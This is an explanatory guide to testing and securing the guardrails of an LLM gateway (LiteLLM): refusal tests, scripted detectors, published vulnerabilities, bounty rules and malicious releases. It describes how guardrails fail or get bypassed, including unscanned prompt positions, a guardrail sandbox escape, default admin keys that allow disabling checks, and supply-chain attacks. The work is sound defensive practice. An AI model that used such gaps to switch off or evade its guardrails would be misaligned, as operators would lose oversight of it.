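The most useful simple test is a harmless request that the policy forbids. Suppose the shop adds an invented phrase, "blue kettle 4417", to its input guardrail's blocklist. No customer would write it and the main model has no reason to refuse it, so a refusal has to come from the guardrail. A harmful request is a worse test because the model may refuse it on its own, and the test would then pass even with the guardrail off.

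Toyoda and colleagues use the same principle before every guardscope measurement. Their software issues one action that the policy must deny. It starts measuring only after the control has refused the action and the refusal has appeared in the log. Otherwise a control that was still starting up would look like one that misses actions.

The shop can run each test in four steps:

1. Send the phrase with a unique request ID, and confirm that the gateway refuses it for the expected reason. An expired API key also causes an error.
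2. Find the refusal in the log under that ID.
3. If the test involves a tool, confirm that the action didn't happen, for example that the payment system shows no refund.
4. Send the same request without the phrase and confirm that the model answers. A gateway that refuses everything would pass the other three steps.

The phrase tests only the guardrail whose list includes it. In LiteLLM's guide, the test for a personal-data guardrail is a message containing an email address, which should return an HTTP 400 error with the text "Violated guardrail policy". If the guardrail masks the address instead, the shop has to inspect the text that reaches the model. To test a safety classifier, the shop can use a mild example that the classifier flags when called directly.

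Output guardrails are harder to test because the model has to write the forbidden text. LiteLLM's `mock_response` field avoids this by letting the caller supply the answer, which the gateway then processes without calling a model. An operator can fill the field with a phrase that only the output guardrail blocks. Mock answers use no tokens, but they skip the code that converts a real provider's reply, so the operator should also ask the real model to repeat the phrase at least once.

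One successful test covers one combination of settings. Several of the faults in LiteLLM would have escaped a test that used only one:

| What to vary | Fault that a single test could miss |
|---|---|
| API format | Guardrails that received no text from Responses requests |
| Streamed or complete answer | Output guardrails that ran only on streamed answers |
| Position of the phrase | System prompts or tool arguments that no guardrail scanned |
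| API key | A key that still names a deleted guardrail |
| `guardrails` field | A check that runs only because the test request names it |

With three API formats, two kinds of answer, three keys and four positions for the phrase, the shop needs 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 requests. A script can send them after every upgrade and configuration change.

Between upgrades, the shop can test the check once an hour. If all 720 tests in a 30-day month end in a refusal, the shop can be 95% confident that the check fails on less than about 0.4% of such requests, since 3 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.004. This rule of thumb assumes that failures are independent, but they cluster during outages. An hourly test has only a one-in-six chance of falling within a ten-minute outage, so the shop also needs the gateway's count of failed checks.

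### A scripted detector

These tests need a working detector, so they can't show what the gateway does when the detector fails. To find out, the shop can temporarily replace the detector with a small server that returns scripted replies, connected through LiteLLM's Generic Guardrail API.

| Scripted reply | Result the shop should get |
|---|---|
| BLOCKED | A refusal, however harmless the text |
| NONE | An ordinary answer |
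| Edited text | The edited version in the model's prompt |
| An empty or garbled reply | The result that the failure setting requires, and a log entry |
| No reply | The same, after the time limit |

Because the script sets the verdict in advance, the detector's accuracy has no effect on the result. A failed test therefore points to the gateway or its configuration. The server can also save what it receives, which shows whether the gateway extracted the text.

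### Why API conformance scores do not measure safety

Some projects publish a score for how closely their API matches OpenAI's. Developers can use the score to judge whether existing client code is likely to work, but it can rise when a project removes a safety feature, as it did in Han's draft pull request to remove Llama Stack's safety API.

| Version of the code | OpenAI endpoints present | Conformance score |
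|---|---|---|
| With the moderation endpoint | 28 of 146 | 87.8% |
| Without it | 27 of 146 | 89.0% |

The score covers only the endpoints that Llama Stack offers, so deleting one that matches OpenAI's format poorly raises the score. If the score is a simple average across endpoints, the moderation endpoint scored about 55% (28 × 87.8 − 27 × 89.0 ≈ 55). The share of OpenAI's endpoints that Llama Stack offered fell at the same time, from 19.2% to 18.5%.

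A perfect score for a moderation endpoint would show only that it accepts and returns the right fields. An endpoint could earn that score even if it classified every text as safe or if no application ever called it. A score for guardrails would instead have to count refusals and failures, as the scripted detector does.

### What each outside channel finds

An operator's tests cover one installation, while people outside a project look for faults that affect every installation. How they report faults influences which kinds become known. In 2026, LiteLLM received reports through every channel below except the last, research that compares many controls.

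| Channel | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public issues | Guardrails set on a model had no effect | Faults that no user notices |
| Vulnerability databases | Two hooks skipped every ordinary chat request | Weaknesses that the project considers intended |
| Coordinated advisories | Guardrail code could take over the gateway | Faults with no obvious attacker |
| Paid audits | One user could inherit another's session | Code outside the audit |
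| Bug bounties | A flaw in the check of API keys exposed the database | Faults in categories that earn no payment |
| Academic measurement | Five kinds of action bypass every control outside the kernel | Wrong decisions by a control that did run |

Users file public issues only when they expect a guardrail to act and notice that it didn't, but guardscope tries each action whether or not anybody has complained. Toyoda and colleagues also record the exact version of every component so that others can repeat a run. They suggest that developers publish which paths their products inspect, with results that a separate sensor has confirmed. Without that sensor, guardscope labels its output as self-reported and unverified.

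#### The audit and the fixes in LiteLLM 1.83.0

After attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, the company hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the gateway. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, list the flaws that version 1.83.0 fixed:

| Flaw | Who found it | Who could exploit it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user could inherit another user's session | Veria Labs | Someone with a forged login token, if the operator had enabled JWT login | Identify each session by a hash of the whole token |
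| A user could change the gateway's configuration | Lakera, a security company | Anyone with a valid API key | Require the administrator role |
| The gateway exposed password hashes and accepted them in place of passwords | A GitHub user and two researchers at iO Digital | Any logged-in user | Store passwords more securely and remove hashes from responses |

The audit found the most severe of these flaws in a login option that is off by default, so ordinary users were unlikely to encounter it. The password flaw took two reports to understand. The GitHub user pointed out the weak hashing, and the researchers at iO Digital later showed that a stolen hash could be used in place of the password.

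The gateway's configuration includes its guardrails, so a user who could change it could presumably have turned them off, even though none of these is a fault in a guardrail. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point publicly described this flaw in October, along with another that could expose providers' API keys. Version 1.83.9 fixes both. Check Point also advises operators to confirm that the limits on users with restricted roles work. The shop can do this with another refusal test, using an ordinary key to attempt a harmless change that only an administrator may make.

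### Faults in the guardrail code itself

LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python and test them before saving. This code runs inside the gateway, which holds the API keys for every model provider. In 2026, security researchers found two flaws in this feature.

According to NixOS's *LiteLLM*, CVE-2026-59821 arose because the routes that save a guardrail did not apply the restrictions that the test route placed on submitted code. A privileged user could therefore run any Python code in the gateway and read its secrets. Version 1.82.0 fixed this by applying the same restrictions to both the save and test routes.

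CVE-2026-40217 was a weakness in the restrictions themselves. X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026) showed that code submitted to the test route could escape them and run commands on the server. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026) explains that version 1.83.11 replaced LiteLLM's own sandbox with an existing library, RestrictedPython. The routes that save guardrails presumably had the same weakness from version 1.82.0, which extended the old restrictions to them.

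OSV notes that, by default, only someone with an administrator's credential can reach the test route. This confines the danger to people who already control the gateway only if operators protect the credential, and many did not. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of the 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that the security company Wiz scanned on the public internet accepted a published default key or required no authentication. Anyone who found one of those gateways could act as its administrator. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes two other flaws that together could let an ordinary user become an administrator.

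Wiz also found that LiteLLM's route for MCP tools could accept an invalid login token, which gave outsiders access to some of the tools behind the gateway. The flaw did not make them administrators, so they could not use it to reach the guardrail code, as Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) points out. LiteLLM fixed the tool route in version 1.84.0.

Besides upgrading, operators should replace the default key and block the test route at a reverse proxy if they don't use it. They can also run their own checks on a separate server through the Generic Guardrail API. A flaw in a check would then expose that server, which doesn't need the providers' keys. This setup adds a network call and another service that can fail.

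#### Publication before a fix

X41 found the flaw in LiteLLM on 13 February 2026. LiteLLM acknowledged the report five days later and expected a fix by the end of the following week. X41 sent reminders in March, one of which bounced on the day of the supply-chain attack. On 6 April, LiteLLM asked X41 to resubmit the report through GitHub. The agreed period of secrecy ended two days later, and X41 published the details with no patch available, 54 days after finding the flaw.

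Attackers began targeting the test route soon afterwards. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the route on the company's decoy servers between 15 April and 24 May, or about 14 a day. Each request contained a guessed administrator's key. The decoys recorded only attempted attacks, and a gateway with a strong key would have rejected the guesses.

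Publishing early and waiting both carried risks. Operators had no reason to block the test route until 8 April, and LiteLLM had already missed its own estimate by more than a month. A shorter advisory that named the route but left out the working demonstration would have let operators protect themselves while giving attackers less help.

### When vulnerability records disagree

Vulnerability databases let operators look up known flaws in one place, but their entries for LiteLLM's guardrail code conflict on severity and on the fixed version. GitHub's advisory scored CVE-2026-59821 at 2.1 out of 10 (low), while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* scored it at 7.2 (important). The two used different versions of the scoring system, but they also disagreed about the damage. GitHub's advisory rated the effect on the gateway's secrets, integrity and availability as low, while Red Hat rated all three as high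 because the attacker can run any code in the gateway. Red Hat's score is more useful to operators because a gateway's secrets usually include every provider key. An operator who patches only flaws above a certain score could install or skip this fix, depending on the database.

OSV's description of CVE-2026-40217 gives 1.83.11 as the fixed version, but the version range in the same record ends at 1.83.10. A scanner that uses the range would report 1.83.10 as safe. Operators can satisfy both by installing 1.83.11 or later.

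Database entries can also appear long after the fix. LiteLLM fixed CVE-2026-59821 in February, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) gives 8 July as its publication date. The MCP flaw became public on the same day, ten weeks after its fix. Wiz had seen somebody exploit it on a decoy server the day before, so an operator who upgraded only in response to these entries would have been too late.

Some weaknesses never get a CVE number. LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints can forward requests to any address that an administrator enters, including addresses inside the operator's own network. Wiz showed that someone with an administrator's key could use this to steal cloud credentials. LiteLLM considers the behaviour intended, so there is no CVE or fix, and the operator has to restrict which addresses the gateway can reach.

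### What a bug bounty pays for

LiteLLM opened its bounty programme after the March attack. A copy of LiteLLM's security policy sorts reports into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Payment announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Tampering with LiteLLM's packages or container images | $1,500 to $3,000 |
| P1 | Access to protected data without logging in | $500 to $1,500 |
| P2 | A logged-in user exceeding their permissions | None |

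A researcher soon reported through the programme that the code for checking API keys was open to SQL injection, a serious flaw in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.83.7 and advised operators whose gateways had been reachable from an untrusted network to review their database history for signs of misuse.

A guardrail that never runs doesn't clearly fit any category. P2 is the closest, but P2 reports earned no payment under the April terms. The flaws in custom guardrail code would also have been P2, because exploiting them required a login in the default setup. A researcher who tested every route for missing checks could therefore expect no payment, even for finding a gap that exposed many customers' phone numbers.

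LiteLLM could add a category for configured guardrails that do not run. Such reports would be easy to verify, since the researcher could submit the configuration and a harmless request that the gateway should have refused. The programme could exclude disputes over whether a detector should have flagged a particular text, which would be harder to verify.

### Malicious releases and when to upgrade

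All of these tests and reports depend on the installed software being what its developers meant to publish, and twice in 2026 this was not true of LiteLLM.

On 24 March, attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Both contained code to steal passwords and keys, and both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build system. The official Docker image was unaffected. LiteLLM then compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code and found no tampering. It also separated testing from publishing and began signing its Docker images.

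Those measures did not prevent the next attack. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages. This time the malware also reached the container registries.

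An operator who checked the signature on LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have found it valid, because LiteLLM's build system had built that release. In November, LiteLLM began signing releases without a stored key, so attackers have no signing key to steal. But if the build system builds an attacker's code, it could still sign the result.

Refusal tests would not have caught the malware either, since a gateway can block every test phrase while sending the shop's keys to somebody else. A network rule that lets the gateway connect only to its model providers and detectors might have stopped it from sending the keys.

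A short wait before each upgrade would have avoided both attacks, because the malicious versions were gone within a day. But waiting for months is dangerous, as the attacks on the MCP flaw showed. A delay of about a week is a reasonable compromise, except when an upgrade fixes a flaw that attackers already exploit. During that week, the shop can run its refusal tests on the new version in a separate environment, using keys that work nowhere else.
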